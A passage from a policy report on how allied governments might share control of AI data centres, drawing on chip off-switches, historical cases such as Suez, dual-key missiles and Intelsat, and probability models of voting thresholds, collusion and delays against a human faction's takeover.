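An off-switch would still give allies leverage at that point. In Davidson's version, allies could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions a related proposal to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. Washington might benefit from accepting an off-switch, because allies would have more reason to trust its promises and keep sending chips.

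This threat is hard to believe, because destroying the data centres would end the allies' own access to American AI and probably start a conflict with the country that protects them. Expiring licences would be more credible, since allies would only have to stop signing new ones and could start again once Washington restored their access. But American leaders would then need foreign approval every week, which they might find harder to accept than a switch they expected nobody to use.

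Neither version would restrain a faction that used AI against Americans but kept giving the allies access, unless the deal also covered abuses within the United States.

Davidson expects allies to demand off-switches only late in the development of AI, after governments realise how much power is at stake. That may be too late for switches built into chips, which engineers would have to design years earlier.

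### How ready was the hardware in 2026?

The flexHEG memo of August 2024 set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the parts no higher than 6 on the standard nine-level technology readiness scale and set a target of at least 7 for all of them. A few months later, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They thought most other ways of checking compliance with AI agreements still needed years of research.

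Petrie's September 2025 design would need new chips. He expects these to take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. He has also proposed an off-switch that could be introduced sooner, using the security features of existing chips, but he thinks it could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack. Nvidia says its processors have no off-switches.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly funded research programme to develop secure hardware of this kind. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, instead proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres to check how the centres are being used. The equipment might reveal misuse sooner but would not stop it. Its author accepts a reader's objection that a government could avoid the checks by building secret data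 centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 plan still relied heavily on people and buildings. It would put AI chips in facilities monitored by inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and would also check the chips themselves. If doubts remained, operators would shut the facility down. Koopmanschap and Barten hope better technical checks will make complete shutdowns unnecessary, but leave open whether monitoring from outside the chip could cover every chip without built-in security.

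Even a finished design would leave older chips unlocked. Suppose that from today every new AI chip had a perfect lock, the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year and 9% of old chips failed each year. Unlocked chips would make up 35% of the total after one year and 12% after two. But the United States would by then still have unlocked chips equal to about 10 million H100s, only a sixth fewer than it has now. A government could use those for a takeover unless their owners had agreed to retire them or fit them with locks.

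## What happened when governments shared control of other strategic technology?

No group of governments has yet shared control of an AI data centre. But governments have shared control of other things they considered vital, including a canal, a uranium plant, nuclear missiles and a satellite network. In 1946 American officials also proposed sharing control of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. In each case it mattered who owned the asset, who possessed it (had it on their territory or in their staff's custody) and who could veto its use.

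Partners can share control through vetoes, which let each one block an action, or through *duplicate capacity*, which gives each one a comparable plant of its own. If one government seizes the plant on its soil, the others still have theirs.

| Case | Who owned it | Who possessed it | Who could veto | What the governments tried | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal Company | Mostly British and French shareholders | The company's staff, on Egyptian soil | A board with a large foreign majority | Egypt nationalised the company in 1956 | Egypt kept the canal and paid compensation |
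| Eurodif uranium plant | Four European countries and, indirectly, Iran | France | France, in practice | Iran invested in return for fuel | Iran got its money back but no fuel |
| Dual-key missiles | The host owned the missiles, the United States the warheads | Host crews and American warhead custodians | Either government | Both had to agree to a launch | The missiles were gone by the end of 1963 |
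| Intelsat satellites | Member countries, in proportion to their investment | An American company, at first | The United States at first, later no single country | Members tied votes to use of the network | The American share of the votes fell, and Intelsat later became a private company |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan | A United Nations authority | The authority, on the soil of several countries | The plan left this open | The authority would spread nuclear plants among countries | The plan failed in 1946 |

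### Foreign owners of the Suez Canal

The company that ran the Suez Canal had its headquarters in Paris. Hansard's *Suez Canal Company Directors*, a British parliamentary answer, lists 32 seats on its board: 16 French, nine British, five Egyptian (one of them vacant), one Dutch and one American. Britain had bought 44% of the shares from Egypt's ruler in 1875, according to The Caravan (2022), and its government was still the largest shareholder. Hansard (1957) puts the market value of the government's shares at about £29 million on the day before Egypt took over the company.

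The Suez Canal Company ran the canal under a 99-year concession that would expire in 1968. In June 1956 Egypt's representative on the board said that his government would not extend it by "a single second", according to *Suez Canal Company* (The Press, 1956). On 26 July President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the company's nationalisation in a speech in Alexandria. The speech contained a code word signalling his security forces to occupy the company's offices, according to the Wilson Center. *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956) transferred the company's property to the state, promised shareholders the market price and forbade employees to leave their posts.

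Foreigners held 27 of the 32 seats on the Suez Canal Company's board, but the board could not keep Egyptian forces out of the company's offices when Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956. That September, most of the canal's foreign pilots stopped work, with British and French encouragement. Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits. Withdrawing ASML's engineers from American chip factories would probably do more damage than the pilots' walkout, because learning to maintain lithography machines is much harder than learning to guide ships through a canal.

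The owners then tried force. *What's the context* (2016), by British government historians, describes a British government afraid for its oil supplies and frustrated by its military's slow response. Britain and France invaded with Israel in the autumn, and Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships. The invaders withdrew under heavy American financial and diplomatic pressure.

Under the 1958 settlement, Egypt kept the Suez Canal Company's assets in Egypt and paid 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, while the company kept its assets abroad (Hansard, 1958). The payment was close to what the British government's shares alone had been worth. Foreign ownership therefore gave the shareholders a claim to compensation, but no control of the canal.

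### Iran's stake in a French uranium plant

In 1974 Iran, then under the shah, lent $1 billion to France's atomic energy agency and Eurodif, a company building a plant in France to enrich uranium for power stations. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a document from the 1970s that lists France as owning 28% of Eurodif, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The other 25% belonged to Sofidif, a joint company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian, so Iran indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. If France controlled Sofidif, it could direct 53% of the votes in Eurodif.

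After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government repudiated the nuclear agreements. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, according to the Arms Control Association. The French side sued for damages and asked the courts to freeze the loan repayments it owed Iran, according to the law report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), which left France with both the plant and Iran's money.

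France and Iran argued for more than a decade. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reports that the Iranian parliament approved international arbitration under an agreement that included a partial French repayment of $330 million. By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused its last-minute request, according to French newspaper reports relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the fuel.

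France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and kept its indirect stake. But the agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, according to a later statement by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Iran had cancelled the deal first, and France had reason to worry about what Iran would do with the uranium, so the host did not simply break its promise. But Iran's shares did not help it get the fuel when it changed its mind. An ally that helped pay for an American data centre might likewise get its money back years later without ever using the computers.

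### Two keys for one missile

From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 nuclear-armed Thor missiles developed by the United States. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, Royal Air Force crews manned the missiles while American personnel maintained the warheads. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications* describes this as dual-key control. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Italy and Turkey together hosted 45 Jupiter missiles under similar rules.

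Each government could veto a launch only because it had people stationed beside something the launch required. A British crew ran the missile, so American officers could not easily launch it themselves, and the crew could not arm the warhead with its own key. The foreign directors in Suez had votes but physically held nothing comparable.

American custody of nuclear weapons gave less protection against a host country willing to use force. The American custodians worked on foreign bases, where local troops greatly outnumbered them. In 1960 a congressional delegation touring NATO bases worried about how few Americans were guarding some of the weapons. President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, so that a soldier who overpowered the guards would still need a code. The proposals for cryptographic keys on AI chips rely on a similar idea.

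Custody also gave the Americans a way to disable the missiles. During the October 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wanted the custodians in Italy and Turkey to destroy the Jupiters or make them unusable if anyone tried to fire them without his permission. In Britain, crews had 59 of the 60 Thors ready for use. No government is known to have tried to launch over its partner's objection, so the keys were never tested in the situation they were designed for.

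The host's veto covered only the missiles on its soil. If Britain had refused to launch the Thors, the United States could still have used its bombers and its missiles elsewhere. The veto also gave the host no say in other decisions about the missiles. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, and did not consult the Turkish government.

### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

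Intelsat, which Forethought uses as the model for its allied AI project, began in 1964 under an interim agreement. The United States had most of the technology and all the rockets that could launch the satellites. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States and managed the network.

Members held votes in proportion to their investment. The United States started with 61%, Western Europe with 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan with 8.5% together. Later members could take up to 17% of the total, which would reduce every existing share proportionally. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Important decisions normally needed the votes of Comsat, which represented the United States, plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any decision but usually needed some support from other members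 to pass an important one.

The partners accepted this partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement scheduled talks on a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment and votes to its use of the network. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, however much it used the satellites. A major decision could pass in either of two ways:

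- at least four governors voted for it, with two-thirds of the votes between them
- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

The second rule removed the American veto. A member with a 40% share could normally block a decision that needed a two-thirds majority, but not if almost all the other members supported it. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the satellites more.

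Intelsat is the most encouraging of these cases, because a dominant country gave up formal control and the network kept working. But the United States gave up its voting majority over a commercial telephone and television service, and its armed forces had their own satellites. It could also still act outside the organisation. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing satellite systems were in the national interest, and American companies began to build them. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

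American control of rockets also encouraged Europe to build its own. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979.

### The plan to spread nuclear plants among countries

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and all the plants that made their explosive material were on its soil. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed giving all the dangerous work to a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority. Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the two groups behind it. Under the proposal, the Authority would control the world's uranium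 and own the plants that turned it into bomb material, while countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence.

The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to detect violations at a permitted one. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning, whatever its owner claimed to be doing.

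International ownership left the same problem as at Suez, because each plant would stand in a country whose army could seize it. Barnard and colleagues accepted that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against that army, so they tried to make seizure less useful.

The Authority would put similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have comparable ones on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". The Authority would also keep stocks of bomb material as small as practical, so the seizure would not give the country a usable arsenal at once. The consultants estimated that it would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Other countries would see the seizure and could use that time to prepare.

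Balance between countries would matter more than cost in deciding which of them got the dangerous plants. Each host country could choose the site and use the electricity the plant produced.

The protection depended on other countries also being able to seize plants. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would have time after a breach to take over the facilities available to it and prepare for atomic war. That prospect might deter an aggressor, but if it didn't, several countries would race to build bombs. A country with no plant on its soil would have to rely on those that had one.

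The consultants also hoped to "denature" the material, or treat it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. So the estimate of a year's warning may have been optimistic.

#### Why did the plan fail?

According to OSTI's *International Control*, the original American plan left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

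He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned the Soviet Union's secrets and then abandoned the process, having given up little. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with the Security Council veto kept in place. That would have disarmed the United States before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building bombs.

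Baruch concentrated on the veto, which was probably worthless in practice. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, even if they lost a vote at the United Nations.

In December, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

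A better negotiator would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that enough inspection to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered essential to his country's safety, a problem that goodwill might not have solved.

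Another weakness of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was that the American plants would stay where they were while the Authority built others abroad, so the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during construction. This made the plan easier to defend in Washington but gave the Soviet Union less reason to accept it. An allied AI project would have the same problem, because the United States could seize nearly everything until the foreign data centres were running.

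### Duplicate capacity or vetoes?

A veto can stop an abuse before it happens, but only while the partner holding the veto controls something needed to carry out the abuse. The dual keys normally met that condition, but the board of the Suez Canal Company did not. When partners have duplicate capacity on their own soil, the first government is still free to act, but it cannot take that capacity away.

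The two methods also protect different people. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was about war between countries, so it made sense to ask whether a seizure would put other countries at a disadvantage. With AI, the victims might be the host state's own citizens. A veto could protect them if the government misusing AI could not remove it. Duplicate capacity, such as an AI project the allies built for themselves, would mainly protect the allies.

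Duplicate capacity avoids the deadlocks that vetoes can cause, but it means building more plants than is efficient and giving more governments something dangerous to seize. The consultants of 1946 accepted both drawbacks because they thought the alternative was an arms race.

The historical evidence is much better on possession than on which of these methods to choose. Egypt and France both kept what was on their soil despite foreign owners' claims. But nobody built the duplicate nuclear plants, and no host government tried to take the American warheads.

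### Where does AI differ?

A company can copy model weights in hours, while a uranium plant takes years to build, so allies could have their own copies of a model much sooner than the Authority could have built a second plant. Each copy would also be another one that thieves or a later government could take. Unlike a government that returns stolen uranium, one that returns stolen weights may have kept a copy.

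A copy of the weights is useful only with enough chips to run it, and chips are as hard to duplicate as any other machinery. The copy also goes out of date. If Washington stopped sharing new models, an ally would be somewhat like Iran, with a stake in the project but no right to the new models.

Being slightly behind may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being valuable. A country with a smaller nuclear arsenal could still deter a country with a larger one, but we don't know whether a country with 20% of the world's AI computing power could deter one with 70%.

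Under the 1946 plan, any unauthorised uranium mine could have served as a warning, because ordinary businesses had little need for one. The existence of an AI data centre is not a warning in the same way, since businesses use them every day. If all large data centres were international property, an unauthorised one would be a warning, but this would mean taking over an industry that already serves millions of customers.

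Partners sharing AI data centres would also have much less time to respond to a seizure or settle a dispute. The consultants expected a year or more between the seizure of a nuclear plant and a useful arsenal, but officials who seized a data centre with a model already running could use it the same day. Iran and France took over a decade to settle their dispute, and Intelsat's members needed nine years to replace their first voting rules. If an allied site matched an American one but then received no more chips, while the American site kept pace with the 2.6-fold yearly growth of the world's stock, the allied site would have only 38% as much computing power after a year. Partners who wanted duplicate capacity would therefore have to agree on how to share each year's new chips as well as where to put the first ones.

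## How many governments must agree, and what if they collude?

Requiring more governments to agree makes it less likely that they will approve an abuse of AI infrastructure, but more likely that one of them will veto something the partners ought to do. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the governments make their mistakes independently.

### Five governments and one request

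Suppose five governments share control of an AI data centre, and major jobs run there only if at least three of them sign. An official asks to use it for something improper, such as tracking political opponents. Each government has a 10% chance of signing anyway, because it misses the problem, gives in to pressure or sympathises with the official.

The chance that three particular governments sign and the other two refuse is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three sign is 0.81%. Adding the cases where four or five sign brings the total to 0.86%. If all five had to sign, the chance would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

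Now suppose the request is justified, perhaps because it would help find software flaws that attackers are already using, and each government independently has a 20% chance of refusing it. The three-of-five rule would block the request 5.8% of the time. A unanimity rule would block it 67% of the time, because all five governments would agree in only 33% of cases (0.8⁵).

These inputs are invented, because nobody knows how often a government would approve such an abuse. The table shows the results under each rule, and how two changes to the assumptions affect them.

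| Signatures needed | Misuse allowed | Misuse allowed if the host always signs | Misuse allowed with an added 5% chance that all five fail together | Justified request blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 100% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 34% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 67% |

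The third column matters because a host state attempting capture would presumably sign its own request. Under the three-of-five rule, it would then need only two of the other four governments, which would raise the chance of misuse about sixfold, to 5.2%. Partners could avoid this by not counting the signature of the government that will use the results.

If mistakes are independent, raising the requirement from three signatures to four stops another 0.8% of improper requests but blocks another 20% of justified ones. If improper and justified requests were equally common, the fourth signature would be worthwhile only if one case of misuse did at least 25 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. A takeover might easily be that much worse. But justified requests would be far more common, which raises the threshold, so partners might want three signatures for ordinary work and four for the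 few jobs that could help someone seize power.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the same trade-off for constitutions. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that the harm a person expects from group decisions falls as more people have to agree. It reaches zero under unanimity, because each person can veto any decision they expect to harm them. But bargaining also has costs, and *The Rule of Unanimity* recommends requiring everyone's consent only if those costs are negligible. *The Costs of Decision-Making* concedes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only the cost of deciding is considered.

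The argument for unanimity assumes that everyone a decision might harm has a vote. With shared AI infrastructure, the citizens whom governments might spy on would have no vote. Five governments could, for example, unanimously agree to monitor one another's dissidents.

Deadlock would be a bigger problem if permission expired regularly, as it does in several designs for locked chips. Suppose each of five governments had a 1% chance of refusing to sign in any week. Under unanimity, the data centre would have a 93% chance of stopping at least once in a year. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance would be about 0.05%.

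### What if the governments fail together?

The figures for independent mistakes would all be far too optimistic if something could make the five governments fail together. In the table's fourth column, there is a 5% chance that all five sign an improper request, and otherwise their mistakes are independent. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.86% to 5.8% under the three-of-five rule and from 0.001% to 5.0% under unanimity, so unanimity loses almost all its advantage.

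Part of that rise comes from each government being more likely to sign once the 5% is added, rather than from correlation. Even if each government's overall chance of signing stayed at 10%, the chance of misuse under the three-of-five rule would still be 5.1%.

Adding members would help very little. If five of nine governments had to sign, the chance of misuse would still be about 5.1% under the table's assumptions. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, proves a general version of this result. As a group grows, its chance of reaching a wrong majority decision approaches the chance that some shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

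The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *γ* is the correlation between any two of them. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The correlation in the table's fourth column is about 0.31, so the five governments are equivalent to roughly 2.2 independent ones.

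### What would make allies fail together?

Some correlation between votes comes from how groups decide. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists discussion among voters, common sources of information and strategic voting as causes. All three would occur among allies. If the US government said that a secret job was needed to stop an imminent attack, five governments might approve it on the basis of one American intelligence report.

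A shared threat would make officials less likely to question such a report. After a large cyberattack, every allied government might want to act quickly, and each would fear being blamed if it refused a request and another attack followed. That fear might be justified and the approval correct, but a faction seeking power would have good reason to make its request at that moment.

Several countries could also make the same mistake because they depend on the same patron. If Washington backed a request with a threat to withdraw military protection or access to AI, every ally would be more likely to sign, although South Korea would have more to fear than New Zealand.

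Political movements cross borders, so leaders' views may not be independent. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting authoritarian rule. If their views are independent, the chance that at least five of them want it is only 0.09%. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a political wave that gives each leader a 50% chance of wanting it. Most of the nine would want it in half of those waves, so the chance of an authoritarian majority would be at least 5%, even if each leader's average chance were still 10%.

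Secret cooperation between intelligence services is perhaps the most worrying cause, because it has led democracies to tolerate serious abuses together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Poland, Romania and Lithuania let the CIA hold prisoners at secret sites on their soil, as the European Court of Human Rights later ruled. All three countries had elections and courts, but secrecy kept most voters and judges from learning of the prisons until the prisoners had gone.

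Collusion is a difficulty for any plan that starts with the Five Eyes. Forethought chose them as founders because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which would make an AI project easier to secure. But their agencies have also long worked together in secret, so their approvals are less independent than those of five governments with little in common.

### Could more signatures make each government less careful?

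The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a similar problem in nuclear security. After September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that extra guards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error (one cause defeating several safeguards), social shirking and overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three.

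Governments could shirk by assuming that another government had examined a request properly. If this raised each one's chance of signing an improper request from 10% to 30%, the three-of-five rule would allow misuse 16% of the time, compared with 10% for one careful government deciding alone. Governments might also overcompensate by building a more dangerous system because the shared lock made it seem safe.

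The voting rule can change how people vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who know that their vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. Such a juror may set aside her own doubts, reasoning that the eleven others must have seen evidence of guilt. In the model, requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals.

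*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, but the groups' decisions did not fully match the theory. A German official deciding whether to sign might reason the same way and conclude that her own doubts are probably mistaken if Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have all approved the job. The 10% chance of error would then rise as the rule became stricter.

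#### Is unanimous approval a warning?

Under ancient Talmudic law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains this rule as a safeguard against judges who might not be free, because a ruler who controls the whole court will get a unanimous verdict, while free judges will usually produce at least one dissent.

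By his reasoning, approval by all five governments can be weaker evidence that a request is justified than approval by only four. Suppose that free governments sign 80% of justified requests and 10% of improper ones, but there is a 5% chance that somebody controls all five governments and has them sign everything. Four signatures and one refusal are then about 910 times as likely for a justified request as for an improper one. Five signatures are only about seven times as likely, because controlled governments would sign the improper request too.

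Most routine work would get all five signatures, so partners could not practically reject every unanimous request. They could instead send unanimous approvals of unusual jobs to an outside auditor. A faction that knew this might arrange a token refusal, though it would then have to manage the votes more carefully.

The Sanhedrin also made its junior judges vote first, so that they could not defer to senior ones. An allied board could have its smallest members vote before the United States, or collect all votes in secret. Either method would make members less likely to copy each other's votes, but would not reduce pressure applied before the meeting.

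### Do coalitions of democracies resist authoritarian rule?

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition to be safer than a single democracy. Each member fears that the others might dominate it, so the members will demand checks and balances. And few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

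The argument about fear seems stronger, because it doesn't require any leader to be virtuous. But that fear protects governments more than citizens. The Dutch government would insist on rules against an American takeover of the Netherlands, but might care much less about American surveillance of Americans. The argument about the median leader depends on leaders being independent of one another, so it would be much weaker if the same political shift happened in several member countries. It also assumes that the median leader decides, but under Forethought's plan the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone.

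Public opinion gives the case some support. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of people in 24 countries, 64% of whom thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an allied AI project, the figure was 31%. But support from nearly a third of people is still enough to help an authoritarian party into government in many democracies.

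### Could the coalition dominate everyone else?

Even a coalition that avoided authoritarian rule at home might become too powerful abroad. Forethought considers what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself. The governing board of the first AGI project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If the project gained a large enough lead, it might in effect become a world government by automating most of the economy, building an army and stopping anyone else from developing similar AI.

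Forethought calls this speculative, but thinks it plausible enough to affect who should build AGI. A company's own government could monitor it and take control of it. If a single government built AGI, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it gave them copies of the model. A coalition would have fewer outside opponents and more military power than any one member, and it could contain the entire chip supply chain.

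If the supplier states join the coalition, they can check it from within by voting, but countries outside lose the partners who could have restrained it. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. Everyone else would depend on checks that the members had designed mainly to protect themselves from one another.

Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million people widens representation a hundred-million-fold, while extending votes from several hundred million people to eight billion would widen it about tenfold. This comparison is useful for judging how many viewpoints affect a decision, but of little use for judging how the coalition would treat the people left out.

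Forethought suggests that the coalition reassure excluded countries by sharing the benefits of AGI and credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Without such promises, those countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack the data centres. But it would be difficult to find anyone who could enforce the promises once the coalition no longer needed anything from the excluded countries.

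Forethought would also make the governing arrangements temporary, as Intelsat did. Its draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI being developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But if AGI led to overwhelming power in a year or two, the temporary arrangements would still be in force during the most dangerous period, and those who benefited most from them would negotiate the permanent ones.

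Some proposals would give the coalition a monopoly from the start. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. That would end the race between developers, but if the members colluded, nobody outside would have a comparable system.

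*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any power making a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to disable its AI projects. The same threat from outside might restrain a coalition, but the sabotage would come from countries such as China or Russia, which have their own reasons for opposing a group of democracies.

### Who should be able to halt a shared project?

An international body could combine a monopoly with outside restraint by holding most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few monitored sites while its member states kept the power to halt it. If any 30% of the members could together activate off-switches, misuse could continue only if more than 70% tolerated it. A low threshold for stopping the body would therefore make collusion harder.

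The body could have its own weaker penalties, such as restricting a member's access to the best models, and require larger majorities for more serious penalties. Its sites would be far from cities, so that if both the votes and the off-switches failed, a country with suitable missiles could destroy the sites without killing many people nearby. Only well-armed states would have this last safeguard, and using it could start a war.

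A 30% threshold could also give one bloc a permanent veto. In a body with 90 members, the European Union's 27 countries could stop all advanced AI work by themselves. That might be useful if the EU were the only group to notice an abuse, but the EU could also misuse the veto to get better terms in a trade negotiation.

A wrongful stop is more likely if one government can act alone, as Forethought's plan might allow. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance of misusing its off-switch in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, in that year and about 60% over ten years.

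Requiring two governments to act together would make wrongful stops much rarer, but might let a real takeover continue. The table assumes that one of the nine governments is carrying out the takeover, so only the other eight would consider stopping it. It also assumes that the governments act independently, and its inputs are invented too.

| Governments needed to stop the data centres | Wrongful stop in a year | Takeover not stopped, if each ally has a 20% chance of refusing to act | Takeover not stopped, if each ally has a 70% chance of refusing to act |
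|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.6% | Under 0.001% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 0.008% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 55% |

If allies would usually act against a takeover, requiring two of them to agree seems clearly better than letting one act alone. But if most would be too afraid of the host government to act, requiring two could let a quarter of takeovers continue. Fear of Washington would affect several allies at once, so the true figures could be considerably worse than those in the last column.

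### What could a delay achieve?

A shared lock that eventually fails could still give courts, legislators or allies time to stop an abuse. As an illustration, suppose they would take 90 days on average, with the same chance of succeeding each day. A delay of one week would give them a 7% chance of stopping the abuse in time, a month 28% and three months 63%. Some institutions can respond much faster than others, and a faction would try to obstruct all of them.

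#### Courts

A final court decision can take weeks or months. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills on 2 June 1952, 55 days after he ordered it. Anthropic sued over its exclusion from Pentagon work on 9 March 2026, and a judge in California temporarily blocked one of the two designations behind it on 26 March. But an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, which stayed in force while the company waited until 25 September for a ruling. If the chips were locked, the government would have to wait instead, because it couldn't use them while the case continued. That helps only if the government would obey a court that ruled against it, or if the ruling would persuade soldiers and officials to stop cooperating with it.

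#### Elections

A delay of weeks or months would matter a great deal just before an election and much less afterwards. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, so a three-month delay starting at a random time would have about a one-in-eight chance of including an election. But a faction would choose its time deliberately, and might act soon after a vote or use AI to influence the next one.

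#### Leaks and warnings from inside

Employees might reveal an abuse within days if they knew about it and had somewhere safe to report it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes protections for whistleblowers and a formal channel for technical staff to dissent. It would also let staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause, and have Congress create a board with binding authority over important decisions, such as training new models.

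For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system that sends top officials intelligence about threats. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her warnings would go to the project's board, its auditors and selected officials in the executive branch, so if those officials were behind the abuse, they would quickly receive the warning about it. Allies sharing a project could ask that their own inspectors and several congressional committees receive copies too.

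#### Allied responses

Allied governments could use a few weeks to compare evidence, warn their citizens and secure the data centres on their soil. Most of their stronger economic measures would take months. Cutting off new chips would take about four months to push the American share of computing power below half, even if Washington could not stop supplies to everyone else. A one-week delay would therefore do little for allies with no plans, but it might give allies that had agreed in advance what to do enough time to stop renewing signatures or suspend deliveries.

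Waiting can also weaken the allies. In Forethought's essay on middle-sized countries, Tom Davidson argues that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead economically and militarily. A delay gives the allies time to organise only if it also slows the host. If a faction could keep improving its AI during three months of negotiations, it might be in a stronger position by the end.

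#### When is delay worthless?

Delay does not help if nobody discovers the abuse, if a faction already has a usable copy of the model and enough unlocked chips to run it, or if the faction needs only a few hours of computing. It also would not have helped against the June directive that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, because the harm began when the service stopped.

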